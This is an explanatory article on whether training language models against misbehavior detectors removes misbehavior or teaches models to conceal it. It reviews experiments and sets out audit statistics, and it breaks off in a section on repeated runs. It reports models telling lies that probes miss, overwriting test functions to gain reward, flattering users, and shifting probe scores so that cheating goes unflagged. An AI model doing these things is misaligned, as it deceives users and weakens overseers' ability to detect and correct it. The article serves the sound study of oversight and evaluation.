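# Statistical errors that make concealed misbehavior look like removed misbehavior after training against a detector

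## What does a fall in detector flags tell us?

Companies that train large language models use automatic detectors to find misbehavior in the models' outputs, such as lying to a user or deleting a test that the model's code failed instead of fixing the code. A developer can also use the detector in training, reducing the model's reward whenever the detector raises a flag. If the detector then raises fewer flags, the model may be misbehaving less, or it may be misbehaving in ways the detector no longer catches. The number of flags alone is not enough to tell which has happened. Further measurements can distinguish the two, but they are open to several statistical errors, some of which have long been known from the study of imperfect medical tests.

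### Detectors and penalties

Two kinds of detector are common. One is a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes and writes text. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a simple probe, a logistic regression on the middle layer's activations at the last token of the answer. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The other is a second language model, often called a judge, which reads the first model's output and grades it against a written description of the misbehavior.

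Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained models against a probe and against a judge, and set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of the innocent examples in a validation set.

Developers usually apply the penalty through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program rewards each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more frequent. In the coding tasks of Wong and colleagues, an answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for compiling, and the model could get these points without solving the problem by overwriting the function that ran the tests. A penalty reduces the reward when the detector flags such an attempt.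 Detectors can also be used less directly. Cundy and Gleave used theirs only to help label which answer in a pair was better, and the model then learned from the labels.

Cundy and Gleave set the reward at 2 for a lie that escaped the detector, 1 for a truthful answer, and −1 for a lie that the detector caught. If the detector catches a share *r* of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r*, which is more than the reward for a truthful answer whenever *r* is below one third. A detector that catches 80% of lies lowers the average to −0.4, so lying at random is worse than telling the truth. But the model can also improve on −0.4 by shifting to lies that the detector misses, which earn up to 2. Cundy and Gleave note that the best policy under such a scheme is therefore still undetected deception, though experiments are needed to show whether training finds it.

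Developers compare flag rates because a detector can run on everything, while finding out what really happened in a conversation or coding session takes a careful human reader or a check with information that the detector lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, reports that a monitor read the models' written reasoning and flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and about 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had estimated on an internal dataset that 81% of the monitor's flags were right and that it caught 84% of deceptive conversations. The card does not describe using this monitor to penalize the models during training, so the two percentages are only a partial example of comparing flag rates after training against a detector.

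The card's figures on sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, are a closer example. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. It then reported that the sycophancy score on an offline evaluation fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. It did not state whether the same scorer produced both the reward and these figures. If so, part of the fall could come from answers that score lower without being less sycophantic.

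People often treat a detector's flag rate as the true rate of misbehavior. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that researchers who use language models as judges routinely treat the raw scores as estimates of the real quantity, without correcting for the judge's errors or giving a confidence interval.

### Terms

An *episode* is one run of the model on one task or conversation, and is the unit an auditor counts. An *incident* is an episode in which the model misbehaved, whether or not anything flagged it.

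An auditor first has to decide what counts as an incident. A model that deletes a failing test has cheated even if another test still fails and the model gains nothing. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors trained to recognize any attempt at cheating with detectors trained to recognize only successful attempts. It measured how often a detector ranked a cheating episode above an honest one on the same programming problem, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On problems where the model could edit the tests, the detectors trained on successful cheating scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at picking out attempts, while those trained on attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998. The detectors trained on successful cheating were still good at spotting successful cheating. An auditor who counts only successes and one who counts all attempts could therefore reach opposite conclusions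 about the same detector.

Suppose a developer runs a model on 10,000 episodes before any training against the detector, and 400 of them are incidents. The *true misbehavior rate*, incidents divided by all episodes, is 4%. The detector flags 320 of the 400 incidents, so its *recall*, the share of incidents that it flags, is 80%. Recall is called sensitivity in medicine. The remaining 80 incidents are *misses*. The detector also flags about 10 of the 9,600 episodes that are not incidents, which is a *false-positive rate* of 0.1%. (Medical papers usually give the complement, specificity, which is 99.9% here.) The *flag rate*, flags divided by all episodes, is about 330 out of 10,000, or 3.3%. *Precision*, the share of flagged episodes that are incidents, is 320 out of 330, or 97%.

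Relaxing a detector's threshold raises both its recall and its false-positive rate. When Cundy and Gleave relaxed their probe's threshold enough to raise the false-positive rate from 0 to 25%, recall rose from about 35% to 99.8%. Precision also depends on how common incidents are. At the 5% false-positive rate that Wong and colleagues chose, the 9,600 innocent episodes in the example would produce 480 false flags, compared with 320 true ones, so precision would be 40%. Precision estimated on a test set where incidents are common will therefore be too high for traffic where they are rare.

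*Removal* means that training lowers the true misbehavior rate. *Concealment* means that training against the detector lowers its recall by teaching the model to misbehave in ways the detector does not flag. Concealment does not require an intention to hide, and can happen just because unflagged misbehavior earned more reward than flagged misbehavior.

### One observed number and three unknowns

Every flag falls either on an incident or on an innocent episode. Adding up the two kinds gives an identity:

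flag rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

For the example before training, this gives 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.001 × 0.96 = 0.033, the 3.3% above. The formula is standard in epidemiology. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* uses it to relate the share of positive tests to the share of people or animals with a disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it unchanged to a language model acting as judge.

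Anyone who knows recall and the false-positive rate can solve the identity for the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had compared a rapid test of this type with a laboratory test and found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. With those values, the estimated prevalence drops to 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, partly because the validation study included so few uninfected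 women.

The correction worked because someone had measured the test's errors separately. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a lack of suitable data on sensitivity and specificity is perhaps the largest obstacle to using the method. The flag rate is a weighted average of sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so it must lie between them. If 30% of tests are positive and the false-positive rate is below 30%, for example, sensitivity must be at least 30%. Without separate measurements, many combinations of sensitivity and specificity still fit the observed rate, and they can imply very different true rates.

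### The same 40 flags in two worlds

Now the developer trains the model against the detector and runs the trained model on 10,000 fresh episodes. The detector flags 40 of them, down 88% from 330. At least two situations would produce this result.

| | Before training | After training: removal | After training: concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 400 | 38 | 400 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 7.5% |
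| Incidents flagged | 320 | about 30 | 30 |
| Innocent episodes flagged | about 10 | about 10 | about 10 |
| All flags | about 330 | about 40 | about 40 |
| Misses | 80 | about 8 | 370 |

In the first world, the penalty reduced incidents from 400 to 38, as the developer wanted, and the detector works as well as before. In the second, there are still 400 incidents, but the detector now catches only about 30 of them. Reading all 40 flagged episodes would not show which world the developer is in, since about 30 are real and 10 false in either case. The worlds differ in the 9,960 episodes without a flag, which contain about 8 incidents in the first and 370 in the second. Concealment leaves the developer worse off than before training, when the detector caught most of the misbehavior.

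The true rate of misbehavior and the detector's recall can also fall together. If the false-positive rate has stayed at 0.1%, any combination in which incidents multiplied by recall is about 30 would explain the fall in flags. For instance, with 150 incidents and a recall of 20%, the penalty has removed more than half of the misbehavior and hidden most of the rest. Recall can fall even without concealment if training removes the easily detected incidents and leaves the difficult ones.

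If a developer puts the 80% recall from before training into the formula, the answer is 38 incidents. This assumes that recall did not change, and therefore that training removed misbehavior rather than concealing it.

The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the danger of that assumption with a thought experiment about whole models. Suppose that 90% of the models a developer might train are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals the developer did not intend, and that a test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. If the developer keeps the test out of training and only discards the models that fail, then 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If failing the test is penalized during training, the post's estimate of that chance is only 10%, the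 same as with no test, because training turns models that would have failed into misaligned models that pass. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, whereas the 10% rests on the premise that the test is easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails is close to another misaligned model that passes.

A fall in detector flags can mean that misbehavior has fallen or that it has shifted to a form the detector misses. Experiments with independent labels have found both outcomes. Jiang and colleagues saw cheating itself fall under a penalty, while Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, saw an unflagged form of cheating replace the flagged one. They note that someone relying only on the detector "might incorrectly conclude that this policy is hack-free". Wong and colleagues also found that a detector's accuracy before training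 was a poor guide to how well it worked once training had begun.

### Five ways to get the answer wrong

An auditor who wants to know whether the 40 flags reflect removed or concealed misbehavior has to collect more evidence, which is often difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI had two models continue recorded sessions of internal coding work, and a monitor graded the results for misalignment from 0 to 4. For each model, 0.01% of the results reached grade 3 and none reached grade 4. OpenAI used 21 transcripts to estimate the monitor's recall at grade 3 on real internal sessions, and its reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor had graded 3 or 4. It also warned that the results are less informative about outside use, where the distribution of tasks is different.

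Five statistical errors are easy to make with evidence of this kind:

1. When misbehavior is rare, an audit may contain so few incidents that a fall in their number, even to zero, could be luck.
2. An auditor who reads only flagged episodes can measure precision but never sees a miss, and so learns nothing about recall.
3. If the auditor retests the tasks on which the model did worst, the results will tend to improve even without any training, because bad luck helped to put those tasks on the list (regression to the mean).
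4. A second detector may overlook the same incidents as the first, in which case its agreement adds little.
5. Conditions may shift between training and audit, or between the audit and ordinary use, so that a recall or a misbehavior rate measured in one setting is wrong for the other.

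## What happened in experiments where the true rate was known?

To tell whether training removed misbehavior or concealed it, researchers need *ground truth*, a label of misbehavior that does not depend on the detector being tested. Cundy and Gleave built tasks that supply such labels for lying, and Wong and colleagues did the same for cheating on programming tests, agreeing with mistaken patients and inventing facts. Some of their models actually misbehaved less. Others misbehaved in most of their answers but were rarely flagged. In some runs, the penalty kept cheating down but also made the detector worse at recognizing it.

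### Training on labels from a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave used other language models to write a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each conversation contains background facts, a user's question that touches on a sensitive fact, and a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. An answer counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the background, so anyone who can see the whole conversation can check whether an answer is deceptive.

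They trained the lie detector on 5% of the data, using the true labels, and kept 90% for training the model. For each pair in that larger part, a simulated labeler then chose the better answer. The simulation represents a hurried labeler who prefers a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, in which case a careful labeler takes over. The choice was random, with probabilities that follow from the rewards described earlier (2 for an unflagged lie, 1 for the truth, −1 for a flagged lie):

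probability of choosing the lie = e^(reward for the lie) / (e^(reward for the lie) + e^(reward for the truth))

An unflagged lie therefore beat the truthful answer 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for a flagged lie, but the formula gives 12%, as does a follow-up study by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.

Cundy and Gleave used these labels to train Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, in one of two ways. In *off-policy* training, a model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs that it did not write. Training makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. In *on-policy* training, a model learns from answers it has just written. Cundy and Gleave first trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the labels favored. The main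 model then wrote eight answers to each question, the reward model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. On-policy training can therefore reinforce a kind of lie that is rare or absent in the dataset, as long as the model produces it and the reward model scores it well.

To count lies afterwards, they gave the language model GPT-4o the background and the answer and asked whether the answer was a lie. GPT-4o agreed with their own hand labels on 91 of 100 answers, and when they rechecked the other nine, they found that three of their labels were wrong. By GPT-4o's count, the model lied in 22% of its answers before training. The table below shows the results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. The third column is calculated from the probabilities above and each detector's recall, not measured.

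| Training | Detector's recall | Pairs in which the labels favored the lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The first row shows severe concealment. With 57% recall, a lie chosen without regard to the detector earns 2 − 3 × 0.57 = 0.29 points on average, well below the 1 point for the truth, and the labels favored the truth in most pairs. The model still lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all its answers scored below the threshold used in training, so a developer counting flags would have seen very few. Concealment left the number of incidents at 400 in the running example, but here lying became four times as common. This is partly because the simulated labeler was set up to prefer lies that escaped the detector. The 93% is evidence of what training can produce under that incentive, but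 it is weak evidence of how often this would happen with labelers who are merely careless.

Many of the unflagged lies still had higher detector scores than truthful answers did. A lower threshold would have caught more of them.

The second row is a case of removal. Lies fell from 22% to 8%, and the detector's scores for the model's answers looked much like its scores for the truthful answers in the dataset. GPT-4o's error rate is about as large as the 8%. If 9 in 100 of its verdicts on this model were wrong, the true figure could be close to zero or as high as 17%. Errors of that size cannot explain the gap between 8% and 93%.

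The off-policy result is harder to compare because the detector in the third row had a different recall from the other two. Cundy and Gleave therefore varied recall for both methods. With on-policy training, the share of lies jumped to more than 85% once recall fell below about 75%. With off-policy training, it rose gradually as recall fell and stayed below 25% at the levels of recall they considered realistic. They suggest that off-policy training gave the model too little information to learn which lies the detector missed. The model did learn how often the labels favored lies overall, which would explain the gradual rise.

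### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Another part of the training also affected the outcome. On-policy training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, here a copy that had only learned to imitate the preferred answers. Training maximizes

reward − β × divergence from the reference model

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and grows as the trained model favors answers that the reference model would seldom give. The coefficient β sets how much this counts. Developers mostly use the penalty to stop the model's writing from degenerating. In this experiment it also preserved honesty, because the reference model seldom lied.

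With a detector of about 70% recall, Cundy and Gleave could bring lying close to zero by setting β high, while values below 0.05 gave a model that told unflagged lies in about 90% of its answers. At about 91% recall, β mattered much less. The recall needed for an honest model therefore depends on β. It also rose when they used a more accurate reward model. With that reward model, lies went from about 25% of answers at 88% recall to about 90% at 70% recall.

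Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the on-policy experiment on models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, while holding the divergence from the reference model nearly constant. Larger size could have either raised or lowered the rate of unflagged lies, because detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger reward models are also better at learning the labeler's preference for such lies. At a recall of 99%, the share of answers that were unflagged lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. They attribute the fall partly to the larger reference models being more honest. The decline was clear only at a recall of 80% or more, and they had the resources for only a few runs at 405 billion parameters. They also counted unflagged lies using a fixed threshold rather than the one used in training, so the 14% only approximates the share of answers that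 were lies the training detector would have missed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a variant closer to an ordinary penalty, in which any flagged answer gets the −1 reward, whether or not it is a lie. At high recall, it did about as well as the original scheme, leaving 10–20% unflagged lies. Removal is therefore not limited to small models or to schemes with a careful labeler as backup. Both versions need a detector that recognizes nearly all lies on the task. When the researchers trained the detector on a different dataset, it had to flag more than 30% of truthful answers to reach 90% recall on the Qwen family of models.

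### Cheating checked against reference tests

In both studies of lying, the detector's scores came from the original model's activations, so training could change what the model wrote but not how the detector scored a given text. Wong and colleagues computed the probe's scores from the activations of the model they were training, so training could change both.

Wong and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and repeated every experiment ten times with the training data in a different order, because cheating takes hold in some runs and not in others. In the coding environment, an answer could redefine the function that graded it, but they also ran the tests supplied with each problem separately. They labeled an answer as cheating if it passed its own version of the tests and failed the supplied ones, which gave them ground truth without a judge or a probe. They counted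 a run as a failure if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

Without a detector, all ten runs ended in cheating. Wong and colleagues then tried the simplest remedy by subtracting 3 points, the same amount an answer earned for passing the tests, whenever the detector flagged an answer. Most runs still ended in cheating. Compared with before training, models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

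Some of this failure does not require concealment. For a detector that is right 90% of the time, Wong and colleagues calculate that cheating earns 0.8 points on average (3.5 for passing and compiling, minus 0.9 × 3), while an honest attempt earns about 1.25, given that honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. The same calculation can be made for the real detectors, using their results on answers collected beforehand. The probe caught 51% of the cheating answers and flagged 9.6% of the others. At those rates, cheating earned about 1.97 points and honesty about 1.26, so cheating earned more even for a model that did nothing to avoid the probe. For the judge, which caught 67% and flagged 3.5%, the two were almost equal at roughly 1.5 points.

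Recall also fell. In the first three runs trained against the judge, its accuracy on cheating answers dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of judges not used in training dropped nearly as much. A developer would have seen fewer flags partly because the judge was missing more cheating. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty smaller or the detector less sensitive, however, the models learned to cheat despite occasional penalties, without first learning to avoid the detector.

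### Better designs in two other environments

Wong and colleagues used lessons from the coding runs to redesign the penalties in two further environments. In the first, the model answered medical questions that patients had sent to an online service. Each question ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. An answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a real physician's reply and half a point for endorsing a patient's wrong diagnosis, which counted as misbehavior. A language model compared each answer with the physician's reply, and people agreed with 96% of its verdicts in a sample of 50.

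In the other environment, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person and earns points for detail, accuracy and quality. Wong and colleagues created the loophole by doubling the weight on detail. They counted a biography as misbehavior if it scored above 0.7 for detail and the person's Wikipedia entry supported fewer than 20% of its claims. Language models extracted and checked the claims, and people agreed with 88.5% of their verdicts in a sample of 25 biographies.

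The redesign lowered the detector's threshold to raise recall, and replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones, so that honest answers earned points more often. It also used a more capable judge in some cases. With probes, it dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. The last column of the table gives the percentage-point change in the misbehavior rate compared with training without a detector.

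| Environment | Detector | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced misbehavior to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of correct answers. The improved judge did the same for biographies. An independent label recorded the change in every case, so the true rate fell, not just the number of flags. The detector did not cause all of the reduction, however, because easier examples reduce cheating even without one. On the easiest set of programming problems, 60% of the runs without a detector ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the standard set. In medical chat, removing any one of the changes made the result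 worse. In the biographies, the probe did slightly better without the easier examples and with a penalty in place of dropped answers.

### Less cheating and a weaker detector in the same run

The coding experiments also show that a penalty can suppress cheating and weaken the detector at the same time. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating answers from their first three runs without a detector. It caught 92% of the cheating in answers held back for testing. They then used the probe as a penalty in ten new runs. Three repeated the original order of the training data, and seven used a new order. The probe suppressed cheating in both groups.

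They also measured how training affected the probe by comparing its scores on the trained and original models' activations for the same answers. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a negative difference means that the probe rated the same text as more innocent after training. The average difference was 0.0 in the three repeated runs and −0.32 in the seven new ones (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.27). This drop is at least as large as the 0.24 drop in the runs with the simple probe penalty, most of which ended in cheating. Someone who looked only at the models' programs would have judged the repeated and new runs equally successful.

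In another run, Wong and colleagues set the threshold of a different probe so low that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start of training. The model never began cheating regularly in this run, so they treat all the flags as false positives. By the end of training, the probe flagged almost no answers. Its recall on a fixed collection of cheating answers from other runs had also dropped, from 89% to 48%.

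The flag rate in that run fell because the false-positive rate fell, while the true misbehavior rate stayed near zero. The model was not hiding any cheating, so the loss of recall was not concealment in the strict sense. But if the model had begun to cheat later, the probe might well have missed half of it. Even a developer who had independently confirmed that cheating was absent would therefore be wrong to keep relying on the probe.

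When the detector's penalty made up a larger share of the total reward, fewer runs ended in cheating (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's scores shifted further toward the non-cheating end (−0.24, a much weaker correlation). Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them prevented this shift, though some of those runs still ended in cheating.

Flags can also disappear because the model stops producing usable answers. In 12 of the study's 670 runs, most of which used a detector penalty, answers degenerated until they were neither correct nor identifiable as cheating. Measuring how many problems the model solves reveals this failure, but counting flags or cheating answers does not.

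### Accuracy before training and the result afterwards

When Cundy and Gleave changed only the threshold of one detector, higher recall gave more honest models. This gives some support for testing a detector thoroughly first and training only against an accurate one, but the relation does not hold across different detectors and tasks.

Before training, the improved medical probe classified only 61% of answers correctly. It caught 75% of the misbehavior but also flagged 48% of innocent answers, yet the design that used it eliminated the extra misbehavior that the loophole had caused. The improved biography probe was 68% accurate but achieved little, partly because its recall fell once training began. Two judges for the coding task, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1, had nearly the same accuracy before training (86% and 85%), and each caught 67% of the cheating. Models trained against GLM 5.1 cheated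 less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Simulated detectors that made purely random errors did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. Wong and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness during training matters more than its accuracy before it, though they caution that the comparison of judges needs more testing.

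In one experiment, Wong and colleagues used ground-truth labels to drop every cheating answer from training, but the model still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. They did not count an answer as cheating if it overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, so training kept rewarding the model for overwriting tests. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem with detectors trained only on successful cheating.

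Training against a detector can therefore remove misbehavior or conceal it, and the detector's earlier accuracy is not enough to predict which will happen. There is much less evidence on how often each happens. The cheating experiments all used one small model, and Wong and colleagues note that larger models may be capable of more sophisticated behavior. The work on models of up to 405 billion parameters covers only lies that contradict a given text, and every comparison in its training data paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, which is rare in real preference data. In all these studies, the researchers also knew in advance what the misbehavior would look like, so they could write a rule or a prompt to label it. Wong and colleagues expect the cheating in most real training to be more varied and harder to characterize consistently.

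## How much can an audit show when misbehavior is rare?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers could label every answer they tested. A developer usually has ground truth only for a sample, and how much that sample can show depends mainly on how many incidents of misbehavior it contains.

In the running example, a small sample is enough to detect complete concealment. If 4% of episodes are still incidents, an auditor who labels 100 random episodes has a 1.7% chance (0.96^100) of finding none. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is no longer 4%. But if the rate before training had been 0.04%, the same audit would find none 96% of the time even if training had left the rate unchanged.

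### Zero incidents and the rule of three

Suppose an auditor labels *n* independent episodes and finds no incidents. If the true misbehavior rate is *p*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

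Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero incidents in 500 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.6%. If the true rate were higher, the audit would have found at least one incident more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this more general form for early medical trials, where researchers may want a different level of confidence.

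In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output. AdvBench is a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, its rate of harmful output is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still pass 59% of the time. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance of finding nothing at other rates and sample sizes, assuming independent prompts.

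| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, an evaluator needs about 300 prompts if the true rate of misbehavior is 1%, 3,000 if it is 0.1% and 30,000 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is too few for the two lower rates. Kaur assumed these rates rather than measuring them in particular models, so the table shows how large a test needs to be and isn't evidence about the safety of any system.

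A clean result can also be weak evidence that training has helped. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the rate is still 0.1% or that training has halved it to 0.05%. Kaur calculates that zero harms in 520 prompts is 0.77 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. The auditor's probability for the higher rate should therefore drop only from 50% to about 44%. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result lowers it from 50% to about 7%. Kaur uses such cases to argue that existing tests are adequate for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare ones.

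The bound covers only the incidents the auditor would have recognized. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, advises reviewers who see a claim of no side effects to ask how many patients the researchers followed and how thoroughly they looked for harm. In an audit, the detector's recall measures that thoroughness. If a detector with recall *r* never flags an innocent episode and flags none of *n* episodes, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/(*r* × *n*). With 10,000 episodes and the 80% recall from the running example, the bound is about 0.04%. With the detector's 7.5% recall after concealment, it is 0.4%. An auditor who doesn't know the recall can't calculate the bound.

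### Small counts

When an audit finds a few incidents, the usual textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error of an observed rate *q* is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), which is zero when *q* is 0 or 1, so an audit with no incidents would produce an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples gave worse results.

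The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, works directly from the probabilities of each possible count. For *k* incidents in *n* episodes, the lower end is the rate at which *k* or more incidents would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. (When *k* is zero, this gives an upper end of about 3.7/*n*. The rule of three gives a lower figure because it puts the whole 5% on one side.)

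The exact interval contains the true rate more often than its stated 95% and is wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower. The intervals below are exact because excess width is a smaller problem when a narrower interval might lead an auditor to declare a model safe too early.

A fall in the number of incidents may be due to chance. Suppose an auditor finds four incidents in 1,000 episodes before training and none in 1,000 afterwards. If the true rate never changed, each of the four was equally likely to turn up in either sample, so the chance that all four would be in the first is about 1 in 16. This suggests an improvement but is far from conclusive. Smaller improvements take much larger samples to confirm. According to Kaur, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to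 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts each, the chance is about 23%.

### Removal leaves few incidents for measuring recall

An auditor can use all the labeled episodes to estimate the true misbehavior rate, but only those that contain misbehavior to estimate the detector's recall. If training has removed most of the misbehavior, few such episodes will be left for testing the detector.

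Suppose the auditor in the running example labels 2,000 random episodes after training, including episodes that the detector did not flag. Rounding to whole incidents, the expected results are:

| | Removal | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents among 2,000 labeled episodes | 8 | 80 |
| Incidents that the detector flagged | 6 | 6 |
| Estimated recall | 75% | 7.5% |
| 95% interval for recall | 35% to 97% | 3% to 16% |

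Before training, 2,000 labeled episodes would have contained about 80 incidents, 64 of them flagged, giving an interval for recall of about 70% to 88%. If training conceals the misbehavior, the sample still contains about 80 incidents, enough to show that recall has fallen sharply. If training removes the misbehavior, so few incidents remain that the interval includes both 80% and 40%, and the auditor can't tell whether recall has dropped. The more misbehavior training removes, the harder it is to rule out that the detector has become worse.

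In this example, the auditor can still conclude that training removed most of the misbehavior. Eight incidents in 2,000 episodes put the true rate between about 0.2% and 0.8%, well below 4%. This estimate comes from the labels, so it does not depend on recall. Uncertainty about recall matters if the developer wants to keep using the detector. On the next 10,000 episodes, 30 correct flags could mean about 31 incidents at 97% recall, or 86 at 35% recall. It also matters if the auditor suspects that training removed the obvious misbehavior and hid part of the rest, as in the earlier case with 150 incidents and 20% recall.

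To collect 80 incidents after removal, the auditor would have to label about 21,000 random episodes, or about 210,000 if the remaining rate were ten times lower. An audit that finds no incidents gives no information about recall. The auditor could instead choose scenarios where the model is more likely to misbehave, but recall on those incidents may differ from recall in ordinary use.

### The false-positive floor

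False positives also limit what an auditor can see when misbehavior is rare. In the running example, the roughly 10 false flags make little difference when there are 400 incidents. But if training leaves only 10 incidents and recall is still 80%, the detector flags 8 incidents and about 10 innocent episodes, so more than half of the flags are false.

The number of flags falls from about 18 to about 10 whether further training removes the last 10 incidents or conceals them. Chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 9% of the time. The auditor can barely detect the change in a sample of this size, let alone tell whether the incidents were removed or concealed.

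Running more episodes helps only if the auditor also knows the false-positive rate very precisely. Ten false flags among 9,600 innocent episodes before training are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere between 0.05% and 0.19%. If 0.18% of episodes are flagged after training, all of those flags could therefore be false positives.

Pinterest ran into the same limit when it began using a language model to label samples of the images and videos its users see. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) consider a case where 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a rule and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content. If the labeler catches 90% of violations (90% recall), the estimated rate is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. They conclude that the false-positive rate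 matters more than recall when violations are rare, because false positives can inflate the estimate many times over, while missing 10% of violations lowers it by only a tenth.

That conclusion depends on recall staying high. If recall fell to 7.5% after training against a detector, the audit would miss more than nine tenths of the incidents. Pinterest treats an unexpected rise in its figures as suspect until it has relabeled the same content and human experts have checked the items that contributed most. An auditor looking for concealment has just as much reason to distrust an unexpected fall.

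### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The calculations so far assume independent episodes. But auditors often write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times, because new scenarios take more work than new runs. Runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so a model that cheats in one will probably cheat in another.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if knowing the result of one run says nothing about another run of the same scenario, and 1 if all runs of a scenario give the same result. With *m* runs per scenario, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than it would be for independent episodes by a factor called the design effect:

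design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

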